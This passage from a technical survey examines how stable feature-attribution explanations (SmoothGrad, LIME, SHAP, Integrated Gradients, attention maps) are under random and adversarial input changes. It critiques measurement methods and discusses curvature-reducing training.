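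Seed noise may have made perturbation methods look less stable than they are. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) reviews it as a known problem of LIME, and the 2018 paper mentions no control for it. The local Lipschitz estimate magnifies such noise because it divides by the input distance. In the running example, two SmoothGrad runs at $(2, 3)$ with $\sigma = 1$ and 100 fresh copies each typically differ by about 1.2. Dividing by an input distance of 0.1 gives a ratio of 12, and dividing by 0.001 gives 1,200, while the ratio for the expected explanation is about 7. A search for the largest ratio will find these large values caused by noise. The study also compared raw distances between methods whose scores have different scales. Its result is therefore good evidence that LIME, as people used it in 2018, gave unstable explanations, but weaker evidence about perturbation methods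 in general.

### SmoothGrad against C-LIME

Three years later, Agarwal and colleagues measured the stability of the two methods whose equivalence they had proved. For each test point in their three datasets, they drew 10 neighbours from a Gaussian centred on it with variance 0.01, and explained the point and its neighbours with $\sigma^2 = 1$. They then took the largest L1 distance between the point's explanation and a neighbour's, and averaged this over the test set.

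The average fell towards zero for both methods as the number of noisy copies grew. SmoothGrad settled by about 200 copies and came closer to zero than C-LIME. The paper concludes that SmoothGrad is more robust for a fixed number of copies.

This difference must come from sampling noise, because the equivalence theorem covers these networks and the expected explanations of the two methods therefore move by the same amount. In the running example with $\sigma = 1$, a move from $(2, 3)$ to $(2.1, 3)$ changes both expected explanations by an L1 distance of 1.0. With 100 fresh copies for each explanation, the measured distance averages about 1.6 for SmoothGrad and 2.5 for C-LIME. With more copies, both would approach 1.0. The experiment confirms that SmoothGrad needs fewer copies, but it does not show that gradients give inherently more stable explanations.

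Sampling noise in a smooth model decreases as $\sigma$ decreases. This would also explain why both methods converged sooner with a smaller $\sigma^2$ on the bankruptcy data.

### Later comparisons on tables and photographs

SHAP did better in later studies than the 2018 result suggests. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) explained logistic regression and naive Bayes models, which are simple enough that each explanation can be compared with a known answer. SHAP was the most stable of three methods by the local Lipschitz estimate, and a method called LPI was by two measures based on the top five features. LIME was the least stable overall, but its explanations were the closest to the known answers. The Lipschitz estimates used only three neighbours per input and noise with a standard deviation of 1, which is a large change if the features are standardised.

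Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues compared perturbation-based and gradient-based methods on three tabular datasets: German credit, COMPAS, and Adult (census records of 48,842 people). They explained a logistic regression and a neural network at 100 test points per dataset, with 50 slightly changed copies of each point. They tested LIME, SHAP, the plain gradient, Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, with random scores as a control. None was completely stable. SmoothGrad, which is designed to smooth gradients, was the most stable by the representation and output measures, beating the other methods by a modest 12.7% on average.

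Yeh and colleagues estimated max-sensitivity on images by random sampling. The scores below include multiplication by the difference between the image and the baseline. Lower scores mean more stable explanations.

| Method | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 0.56 | 1.15 | 1.16 |
| The same, smoothed | 0.28 | 1.15 | 0.59 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.47 | 1.08 | 0.93 |
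| The same, smoothed | 0.26 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.35 | 0.93 | not tested |
| Deleting random squares | 0.24 | 0.99 | 1.33 |

KernelSHAP was more stable than both unsmoothed gradient methods on both datasets where Yeh and colleagues tested it. Deleting random squares, also a perturbation method, gave the most stable explanations for digits and the least stable for ImageNet photographs. On two of the three datasets, smoothing affected stability more than whether the method was perturbation-based or gradient-based. Yeh and colleagues also prove that a smoothed explanation's max-sensitivity is at most the original explanation's average max-sensitivity over the neighbourhood. On CIFAR-10, however, smoothing made no measurable difference to the stability of Gradient × Input.

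Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, applied three of the measures to six ImageNet networks. They tested only gradient methods and drew 50 random changes for each of 100 images. The table includes two of the six networks.

| | ResNet101: max-sensitivity | ResNet101: relative input stability | EVA-02: max-sensitivity | EVA-02: relative input stability |
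|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.687 | 30 | 0.656 | 134 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.139 | 102 | 0.044 | 17 |
| ERIG | 0.00009 | 1.1 | 0.00007 | 1.6 |

On ResNet101, SmoothGrad was five times as stable as Integrated Gradients by max-sensitivity but less than a third as stable by relative input stability. Its scores changed less, but they were also much smaller to begin with, so the change was larger relative to their size. SmoothGrad had the lower max-sensitivity on all six networks and the better relative input stability on four. The local Lipschitz estimates add almost no information, because random changes to so many pixels all have nearly the same length. For ResNet101, the estimate is the max-sensitivity divided by about 22.

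Myana and colleagues' method, ERIG, follows the same path as Integrated Gradients. At each step it divides the change in output among the pixels, with weights proportional to $\exp(g_i^2 / \tau)$, where $g_i$ is the slope for pixel $i$. With their recommended $\tau = 3$, a pixel with a slope of 0.1 gets only 0.3% more weight than a pixel with a slope of zero. If most slopes are that small, the map is nearly uniform and can hardly change when the input does. On the same networks, ERIG shows no loss in the usual tests of faithfulness, but those tests use only the ranking of the pixels, which even tiny differences can determine. Myana and colleagues warn that stability doesn't guarantee faithfulness.

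### Paraphrased text

A small change is harder to define for text, because a word cannot be shifted by a small numerical amount. Studies usually paraphrase the text instead. But a paraphrase may use different words in a different order, so a word scored in the original often has no counterpart whose score can be compared. Some studies avoid this problem by scoring larger units, such as whole passages or conversation turns.

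Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, tested the stability of explanations for GPT-2 on questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. They duplicated, paraphrased or reordered parts of the prompt and compared explanations only when the model's output stayed the same. Explanations made by removing one part at a time, a form of occlusion, had a rank correlation of 0.81 between the original and changed prompts, against 0.68 for attention weights. Attention did better on top-5 overlap, with 0.88 against 0.83, so the order again depended on the measure.

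Even the 0.81 may be less impressive than it looks. In a typical case, removal gave the question itself 92% of the total score, because GPT-2 can't answer a missing question. An explanation that always ranks the question first is stable, but it doesn't show the user which passage the answer came from.

Sengupta and colleagues propose a method called RISE, unrelated to the masking method of the same name, which credits a passage only for information that the rest of the prompt lacks. Its rank correlation was just 0.31, which they regard as a deliberate shift of credit away from repeated text. However, their theory is inconsistent. They show that two exact copies of a passage both score zero, but also claim that adding redundant text leaves all existing scores unchanged. Adding a copy of a passage with a positive score would therefore have to both reduce that score to zero and leave it unchanged.

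Two other recent studies found that paraphrasing affects explanations, though neither compares the two families:

- *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) computed a consistency score for SHAP explanations of three language models on film reviews. The score was lower for paraphrased text in all 12 comparisons. For BERT on one test set it fell from 0.110 to 0.095. The originals and the paraphrases each have their own score, so this is not a direct comparison of a review with its paraphrase.
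- *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) tries to find which user messages led a chatbot to give an unsafe answer. After the researchers paraphrased the user's messages, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy that combines missed and false detections) fell from 61.9 to 46.9 for whole messages. For shorter passages it fell only from 91.4 to 88.0.

The second result is about accuracy against human labels, so it shows that the new explanations were worse and not just different, which most stability measures cannot show.

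### When an explanation should change

All these measures count a changed explanation as a fault, but the model may behave differently at the two inputs. In the credit model that counts income only up to a cap, two applicants on either side of the cap should get different gradients, because a raise would help only the applicant below it.

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues make this argument with a small network trained to separate two rings of points. Some slightly changed inputs kept the predicted class, but their hidden activations resembled those of the other class. The researchers argue that explanations should differ where the model's behaviour does, so they divide the change in the explanation by the change in the hidden activations or logits. A large change in the explanation then counts as less unstable if the internal change is also large. But this ratio only compares the sizes of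 the two changes, so an explanation that changes in the wrong direction scores the same as one that changes by the same amount in the right direction.

*Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) proves lower bounds on the probability that methods such as SHAP give similar explanations for nearby inputs. These bounds depend on the probability that the model is smooth around those inputs, so a low stability score can result from a model that isn't smooth.

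Whether instability matters depends on the purpose of the explanation, as Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola noted. A developer debugging an image classifier wants to know if it reacts to background noise, even if that makes the explanation erratic. Someone who wants to learn about the subject in the photograph needs the features that consistently matter, and may reasonably want an explanation more stable than the model.

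### Comparing inputs with similar outputs

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, try to separate the faults of the explanation method from those of the model. They object that a small change to an image may not be small for the network. In one of their examples, random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel made the network misclassify about half the noisy copies. So they count an input $\tilde{x}$ as similar to $x$ only if the logit of the predicted class, $F_y$, is similar too:

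$$|F_y(x) - F_y(\tilde{x})| \leq \delta \qquad \text{and} \qquad \|x - \tilde{x}\| \leq \rho.$$

Their measure, output similarity-based robustness (OSR), is the average distance between the explanation of $x$ and the explanations of such inputs. To find these inputs, they train a new generative network for each image, using about 1,500 copies of that image.

They tested eight methods on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays. Most of the methods were gradient-based, and LIME and SHAP were not included. For each dataset they used one well-trained and one badly trained network. On CIFAR-10, for example, the two networks had accuracies of 83.9% and 56.9%. An older sensitivity measure ranked the methods differently for the two networks, while OSR ranked them the same way for both. They take this as evidence that OSR measures the method and not the network.

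The evidence is not strong because OSR uses raw distances. A method with small scores therefore looks stable on every network, and this alone could keep the methods in the same order.

The definition also does not solve the original problem, because two inputs can have the same output for different reasons. The function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ equals 1.01 at both $(1.01, \, 1)$ and $(1, \, 1.01)$. The gradients there are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and both are correct because the output depends on a different feature at each point. OSR would still count the change as instability of the method.

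Matching a single logit does not guarantee a similar prediction. If the logit of the predicted class stays at 5 while the only other logit rises from 0 to 4.9, the probability of the predicted class falls from 0.99 to 0.52. Kiourti and colleagues also choose a large $\delta$, so the only real restriction on the output is that the predicted class stays the same, which several older measures already require.

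The printed training formula reverses the definition. It penalises generated images whose logit is less than $\delta$ below the original's, but not those with a larger gap. With $\delta = 5$ and an original logit of 12, an image with the same logit gets a penalty of 5, while images with logits of 7 or 2 get none. The reported logits do stay within $\delta$, so this may be a misprint.

OSR improves on measures that ignore the output because it excludes inputs on which the prediction has changed, but a test that fully answered the criticism would have to check each explanation against the model's behaviour near each input. For $\max(x_1, x_2)$, that means changing one feature at a time around both points and seeing whether the gradient predicts the result. This is a test of faithfulness, and no measure of stability can replace it. In the experiments of Kiourti and colleagues, SmoothGrad came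 second in stability but last in faithfulness.

### Controls for a sound measurement

Several of the results above would be easier to interpret if the studies had used the same few controls:

- Seed noise: reuse the same random draws for both inputs, or report the variation between seeds next to the variation between inputs.
- Unchanged prediction: keeping the same class is not enough, because the probability can fall from 0.99 to 0.52 without a change of class. A study should limit the change in probability or report it, and state whether the explanation is for the probability or the logit.
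- Scale: divide the movement by the length of the explanation before comparing methods, and report a ranking measure as well. A constant explanation is a useful control, and any method that approaches its stability needs a test of faithfulness.
- Realistic changes: independent noise on every column of a loan application creates applicants whose income and tax payments do not match. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) describes a study that changed SHAP's inputs by shuffling values or inserting the median, and either can be a large change for an unusual applicant. For COMPAS, which has categorical features, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compared real defendants with similar records instead. This guarantees realistic inputs, but only works where the dataset contains close neighbours.

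## Worst-case small changes and the curvature of the model

Random noise seldom moves an explanation as far as a change of the same size that someone has chosen for that purpose. If the model is smooth, a small step $\delta$ changes the gradient by approximately

$$\nabla f(x + \delta) - \nabla f(x) \approx H \delta,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives at $x$. The direction of the step therefore matters as well as its length. In the running example, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2 \, x_2$ at $(2, 3)$,

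$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 4 \\ 4 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix stretches steps along $(2, 1)$ by a factor of 8 and steps along $(1, -2)$ by a factor of 2. A step of length 0.1 therefore moves the gradient by about 0.8 along the first direction and by about 0.2 along the second. For steps of the same length in a random direction, the root-mean-square movement is 0.58.

The gap can be much larger with many features. For a random step of length $r$ in $d$ dimensions, the root-mean-square movement is

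$$\frac{\|H\|_F \, r}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where the Frobenius norm $\|H\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The worst step moves the gradient by $\lambda r$, where $\lambda$ is the largest stretch factor. If the slope changes along only one direction, $\|H\|_F = \lambda$ and the worst step does $\sqrt{d}$ times as much as a typical random one. For a 224 × 224 colour photograph, that is a factor of 388. If the model curves equally in every direction, there is no gap at all.

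*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) makes a similar argument for a model of the form $g(w \cdot x)$ when every feature may change by a small amount. Random changes mostly cancel in the sum $w \cdot x$, whereas changes that all push it the same way add up. But the gradient of this model is always a multiple of $w$, so every score changes by the same factor and the ranking stays the same. The model therefore explains why high dimension makes scores fragile, but not why the most important pixels change, which requires a model that curves less uniformly, like the running example.

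Sarpong and Commey list adversarial manipulation among the failures they trace to unstated assumptions. For the plain gradient, the relevant assumption is that the slope changes slowly around the input.

### Early demonstrations

Ghorbani and colleagues tested 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small image network, classified correctly. They let each colour value change by at most 8, presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 255, and required the predicted class to stay the same. The network's confidence also changed little.

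Randomly raising or lowering every pixel value by 8 left, on average, less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels in the top 1,000. This held for the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. Near-ties in score may partly explain this, because 1,000 pixels are only about 2% of the image. Deliberately chosen changes disrupted the maps far more, and near-ties can't fully explain that. In one example, the map for a correctly classified lorry moved to a cloud above it. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disrupt.

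Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, set a stricter constraint by keeping all the class probabilities nearly constant. They could still make an image's map resemble that of an unrelated image, for example by giving a picture of a dog the explanation of a cat. They tested this on 100 pairs of images per method with VGG-16. The changes to the images were hardly visible, the predicted class never changed, and the output vector moved by a median of about 0.001. All six methods they tested were vulnerable, including Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation. Three other networks gave similar results.

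The networks in both studies are now outdated, but the studies established that a stable prediction does not imply a stable explanation. Ghorbani and colleagues also point out that the gradient is correct at both the original and the perturbed input, because the network's sensitivity differs between them. That defends the method, but it doesn't help a doctor who sees one map and can't know that an almost identical scan would have produced a different one.

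### Measurements on current architectures

Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, searched for the worst small change to images from Imagenette. Their measure scales the gradient maps from before and after the change to length 1, takes the distance between them, and subtracts a penalty if the model's log-probabilities change. It is unaffected by changes in the overall size of the scores and cannot exceed 2.

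After ordinary training, the average was 0.61 for ResNet50 and 0.11 for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. Without the penalty, these values would correspond to maps that turn by about 36 and 6 degrees. The spread for ResNet50 was nearly as large as the average, so some images were much more vulnerable than others.

This transformer used ReLU, so a smooth activation function does not explain its stability. The comparison is a limited guide to deployed models, because Mehrpanah and colleagues trained both networks from scratch on a small dataset and reached accuracies of only 77% and 67%.

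Myana and colleagues report that the stability advantage of their method, ERIG, also holds for adversarially chosen directions on ImageNet networks. But ERIG's maps can be nearly uniform, so this is weak evidence that an informative map would be stable under them.

### Turning the gradient while the output stays fixed

The gradient is perpendicular to the curve or surface on which the output is constant. If that curve or surface bends, someone can move the input along it and turn the gradient without changing the output.

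In the running example, the points $(2, 3)$ and $(2.1, \, 2.72)$ both give an output of 12. The gradient changes from $(12, 4)$ to about $(11.4, \, 4.4)$, which is a turn of 2.7 degrees. The 2019 paper by Dombrowski and colleagues proves that

$$\|n(x) - n(x')\| \leq \kappa \, \ell,$$

where $n$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, $\kappa$ is the greatest curvature of the surface, and $\ell$ is the length of the shortest path from $x$ to $x'$ that stays on it. For the two points above, the limit is 0.051 and the actual movement is 0.047. The path along a strongly bent surface can be much longer than the straight line between its ends, so two images that look alike may still be far apart in the sense that matters here.

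The curvature along a direction $t$ of length 1 within the surface is

$$\frac{|t^\top H t|}{\|\nabla f\|}.$$

A short gradient therefore turns more easily than a long one when the second derivatives are the same. Second derivatives alone can mislead, because halving a model's output halves both $H$ and the gradient but doesn't change the curvature of the surface or the picture that the user sees.

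*Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Dombrowski, Anders et al., 2020) drops the condition that the output stays constant. If $\|H\|_F$ never exceeds $H^*$, a step of length $r$ changes the plain gradient by at most $H^* r$.

### From ReLU to softplus

A ReLU network has no such limit. Its gradient is constant on each linear piece and jumps at the border to the next, so $H$ is zero inside the pieces and undefined at the borders. For example, the gradient of $\max(x_1, x_2)$ changes by 1.41 across the border, however small the step. The 2020 paper extends its analysis to ReLU networks with a bound that depends only on the weights. Such a bound can limit the size of a jump, but the jump still doesn't shrink as the step gets smaller.

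Softplus rounds off the corner:

$$\text{softplus}_\beta(s) = \frac{1}{\beta} \ln\bigl( 1 + e^{\beta s} \bigr).$$

The slope of softplus is $p = 1/(1 + e^{-\beta s})$, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Its second derivative is $\beta \, p(1 - p)$, which is largest at $p = 1/2$, where it equals $\beta / 4$. A larger $\beta$ makes the bend sharper and closer to ReLU's corner.

We can see the effect by writing $\max(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and replacing the ReLU. The table shows what happens when the input moves from $(1.01, \, 1)$ to $(1, \, 1.01)$.

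| | Movement of the gradient | Output at $(1.01, \, 1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.41 | 1.01 |
| Softplus, $\beta = 100$ | 0.65 | 1.013 |
| Softplus, $\beta = 10$ | 0.07 | 1.07 |
| Softplus, $\beta = 1$ | 0.007 | 1.70 |

The gradient becomes two hundred times as stable, but with $\beta = 1$ the output is wrong by 0.69, so the stable explanation describes a noticeably different function.

### Softplus as an average over noise

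Softplus is exactly what one gets by averaging ReLU over random noise from a logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the Gaussian. The proof takes a few lines. Let $\varepsilon$ be the noise and consider the average $\mathbb{E}[\text{ReLU}(s - \varepsilon)]$. ReLU has slope 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, so the slope of the average is the probability that $\varepsilon$ is less than $s$. For logistic noise of scale $1/\beta$,

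$$P(\varepsilon < s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta s}},$$

which is the slope of softplus. Both functions approach zero as $s$ goes to minus infinity, so they are equal everywhere.

SmoothGrad does almost the same thing to a single unit $\text{ReLU}(w \cdot x)$. Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ on every feature adds noise of standard deviation $\sigma \|w\|$ to the sum $w \cdot x$. A Gaussian with standard deviation $1.74/\beta$ is close to the logistic distribution of scale $1/\beta$, and their cumulative probabilities never differ by more than about 0.014. For one unit, SmoothGrad therefore nearly matches the plain gradient of softplus with

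$$\beta = \frac{1.74}{\sigma \|w\|}.$$

In the $\max$ example with $\sigma = 1$, this gives $\beta \approx 1.2$. The softplus gradient moves by 0.009 and SmoothGrad by 0.008.

The 2019 paper claims an exact version for several features, each with its own logistic noise. This version is only approximate, because the proof assumes that a weighted sum of logistic variables is also logistic, which is false in general. The error is small in practice. Depth makes a bigger difference, because SmoothGrad adds noise only at the input, whereas replacing the activation function smooths every unit in every layer. Dombrowski and colleagues still found that the two methods produced similar-looking maps for deep networks. Softplus needs one gradient, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50.

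Both kinds of smoothing made the explanations harder, but not impossible, to manipulate. They largely restored the original maps of images that had been altered to mislead the unsmoothed method. When the researchers altered images to mislead the smoothed methods directly, the resulting maps resembled the intended ones less, and the changes to the images were at least as visible as before.

### Do perturbation-based methods share the weakness?

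C-LIME has the same expected explanation as SmoothGrad on continuous models, so it has the same resilience and remaining weakness. Masking methods use only the model's outputs, so a jump in slope doesn't destabilize them. For example, on $\max(x_1, x_2)$ with positive inputs and a zero baseline, the Shapley values move at most about 1.14 times as far as the input.

What can disturb them is a steep output at one of the masked inputs, even if nothing happens at the input itself. Consider

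$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min\bigl( \max( 100 \, (x_1 - x_2 - 1), \; 0 ), \; 1 \bigr)$$

with a zero baseline. At $(1, 1)$ and at $(1.01, \, 1)$ the output is 0 and so is the gradient. But masking $x_2$ gives an output of 0 in one case and 1 in the other. The Shapley values jump from $(0, 0)$ to $(0.5, \, -0.5)$, and the occlusion score of $x_2$ goes from 0 to −1. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad with a small $\sigma$ show no change worth mentioning. So masking replaces one vulnerability with another. Curvature near the input matters less, and steepness far from it matters more.

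Averaging over many masks dilutes the effect of a small input change if only a few masked inputs are affected. It won't help much if a chosen change shifts the output on most of them. Image networks are known to be steep in some directions, because small chosen changes can flip their predictions. How often this happens to LIME or KernelSHAP in practice is unclear. Neither of the early studies tested them. LIME and SHAP did badly in the worst-case searches by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, but those searches did not separate the effect of input changes from noise due to the random seed.

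A developer can also alter the model itself so that its explanations mislead while its predictions stay almost the same.

### Training for lower curvature

Smoothing an explanation does not change the deployed model. The alternative is to train a model whose slope changes less, and Mehrpanah and colleagues compared several ways to do this on Imagenette. Lower sensitivity means a more stable gradient map.

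| Training | Accuracy: ResNet50 | Accuracy: ViT-B/16 | Sensitivity: ResNet50 | Sensitivity: ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 67% | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Gradient penalty | 84% | 74% | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 68% | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79% | 66% | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Smoother units from the start | 75% | 63% | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Smoother units after training | 10% | 59% | 0.00 | 0.06 |
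| Large learning rate | 83% | 73% | 0.10 | 0.07 |

The most stable ResNet50 had its activation function replaced with softplus after training, which reduced its accuracy to 10%, chance level for Imagenette's ten classes. Softplus adds a little to the output of every unit, and these errors probably build up through the layers. Training with smooth units from the start lowers accuracy by two to four points instead.

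The gradient penalty gave the best accuracy but made training take about four times as long. Mehrpanah and colleagues call it explicit curvature regularisation, but the formula penalises the length of the log-probability's gradient, not the log-probability's second derivatives. Adversarial training, which trains the network on inputs altered to increase its error, helped ResNet50 less than the gradient penalty did.

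Their own proposal costs almost nothing, since it only raises the learning rate. Near a minimum of the training loss with curvature $c$, each step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance to the minimum by $1 - \eta c$. If $\eta c$ is greater than 2, the steps overshoot by more and more. Training can therefore settle only where

$$c < \frac{2}{\eta}.$$

This concerns curvature with respect to the weights, whereas explanations depend on curvature with respect to the input. The two are related because the first layer computes $Wx$, so a small change in $x$ has the same effect as some small change in $W$. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove a theorem based on this relation, but it assumes, among other things, that a ratio linking the two kinds of curvature does not fall as the learning rate rises. The measurements are better evidence than the theorem, and they show that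 learning rate alone can change explanation stability by a factor of six on ResNet50. Studies that compare explanations between networks should therefore report the learning rate. The measurements cover accuracy, stability and computation, but not faithfulness.

### Penalising second derivatives

The 2020 paper by Dombrowski and colleagues does penalise second derivatives. It adds $\zeta \|H\|_F^2$ to the training loss, where $\zeta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Computing $H$ in full would take one backward pass per input feature, so they estimate the norm with random vectors:

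$$\|H\|_F^2 = \mathbb{E}\bigl[ \|H v\|^2 \bigr], \qquad v \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

Each random vector takes two backward passes. In the running example, the average is 68. The estimate samples random directions, but the penalty also limits the curvature in the worst direction, because $\lambda$ is never larger than $\|H\|_F$.

They also recommend smoother activation functions and weight decay. For a fully connected network, they prove an upper bound on $\|H\|_F$ made up of products of the layers' weight norms, so smaller weights reduce the bound. But smaller weights also tend to shorten the gradient, and if the gradient and $\|H\|_F$ shrink together, the map looks no more stable.

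Training networks on CIFAR-10 with these techniques made their explanations for original and changed images correlate more strongly, and combining all three worked best. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy. The changed images, which the paper calls adversarial, were made by adding Gaussian noise of 0.5% to 2.5% of the pixel range. The experiment therefore supports the claim that explanations become more stable under random noise, but only the theory supports the claim that they are protected against deliberately chosen changes.

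### Adversarial training with feature-map smoothing

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) combines adversarial training with a layer that blurs the network's internal feature maps. The blurred maps pass through a small learned layer and are then added to the originals, so the network can still use fine detail. The table shows the results for the plain gradient on two of the paper's three datasets. Relative output stability compares the change in the explanation with the change in the logits, and lower is better. The faithfulness score is higher when removing high-scoring pixels hurts the network more.

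| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial and smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-10: relative output stability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| CIFAR-10: faithfulness | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Imagenette: accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| Imagenette: relative output stability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| Imagenette: faithfulness | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

Adversarial training made the maps more similar under Gaussian noise, and smoothing improved this further. But adversarial training worsened relative output stability, and smoothing recovered only part of the loss. The ordinary network still had the best value in all six combinations of dataset and explanation method. One likely reason is that the measure divides by the change in the logits. Adversarial training makes the logits less sensitive to the input, so the ratio can be larger even if the explanation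 changes less.

The loss of accuracy, almost 30 points on Imagenette, is harder to justify. The adversarially trained network still classified only 12% of images correctly when they were altered to cause errors. Bhusal and colleagues compared explanations only on images that all three networks classified correctly, so the stability scores don't reflect the lost accuracy. They also tested the explanations with noise, not with changes chosen to alter the explanations.

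They then showed plain gradient maps to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average trust rating was 2.02 for the ordinary network, 3.08 after adversarial training and 3.14 with smoothing. Participants liked maps that matched the object. This shows that the new maps are easier to read. But people can also trust a clear map of the wrong pixels, and here they trusted the less accurate networks more.

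### Attention maps

Transformers offer another kind of explanation, the attention map, which shows how much weight the model puts on each patch of an image. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that training which stabilises gradients often fails to stabilise attention maps and can make them worse.

They attribute this to softmax, which makes the weights in each row add up to 1. If a model can put all its attention on either of two patches, the weights can move from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$, a distance of 1.41. If the larger weight can never exceed 0.6, they can move by at most 0.28. The maximum movement therefore depends on how concentrated the attention can become, and a larger learning rate tends to allow more concentration. Their theorem bounds how far the weights can move under any change of input, however large, so it provides little information about how far a small change will move them.

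Their experiments support the explanation, since more concentrated attention was also more sensitive. When they replaced softmax with a form of attention whose weights don't have to add up to 1, a larger learning rate stabilised the attention maps too. The benefit depended heavily on the activation function inside the new attention layers. A developer also can't apply the change to an existing transformer, because the new layers can't reuse its pretrained weights.
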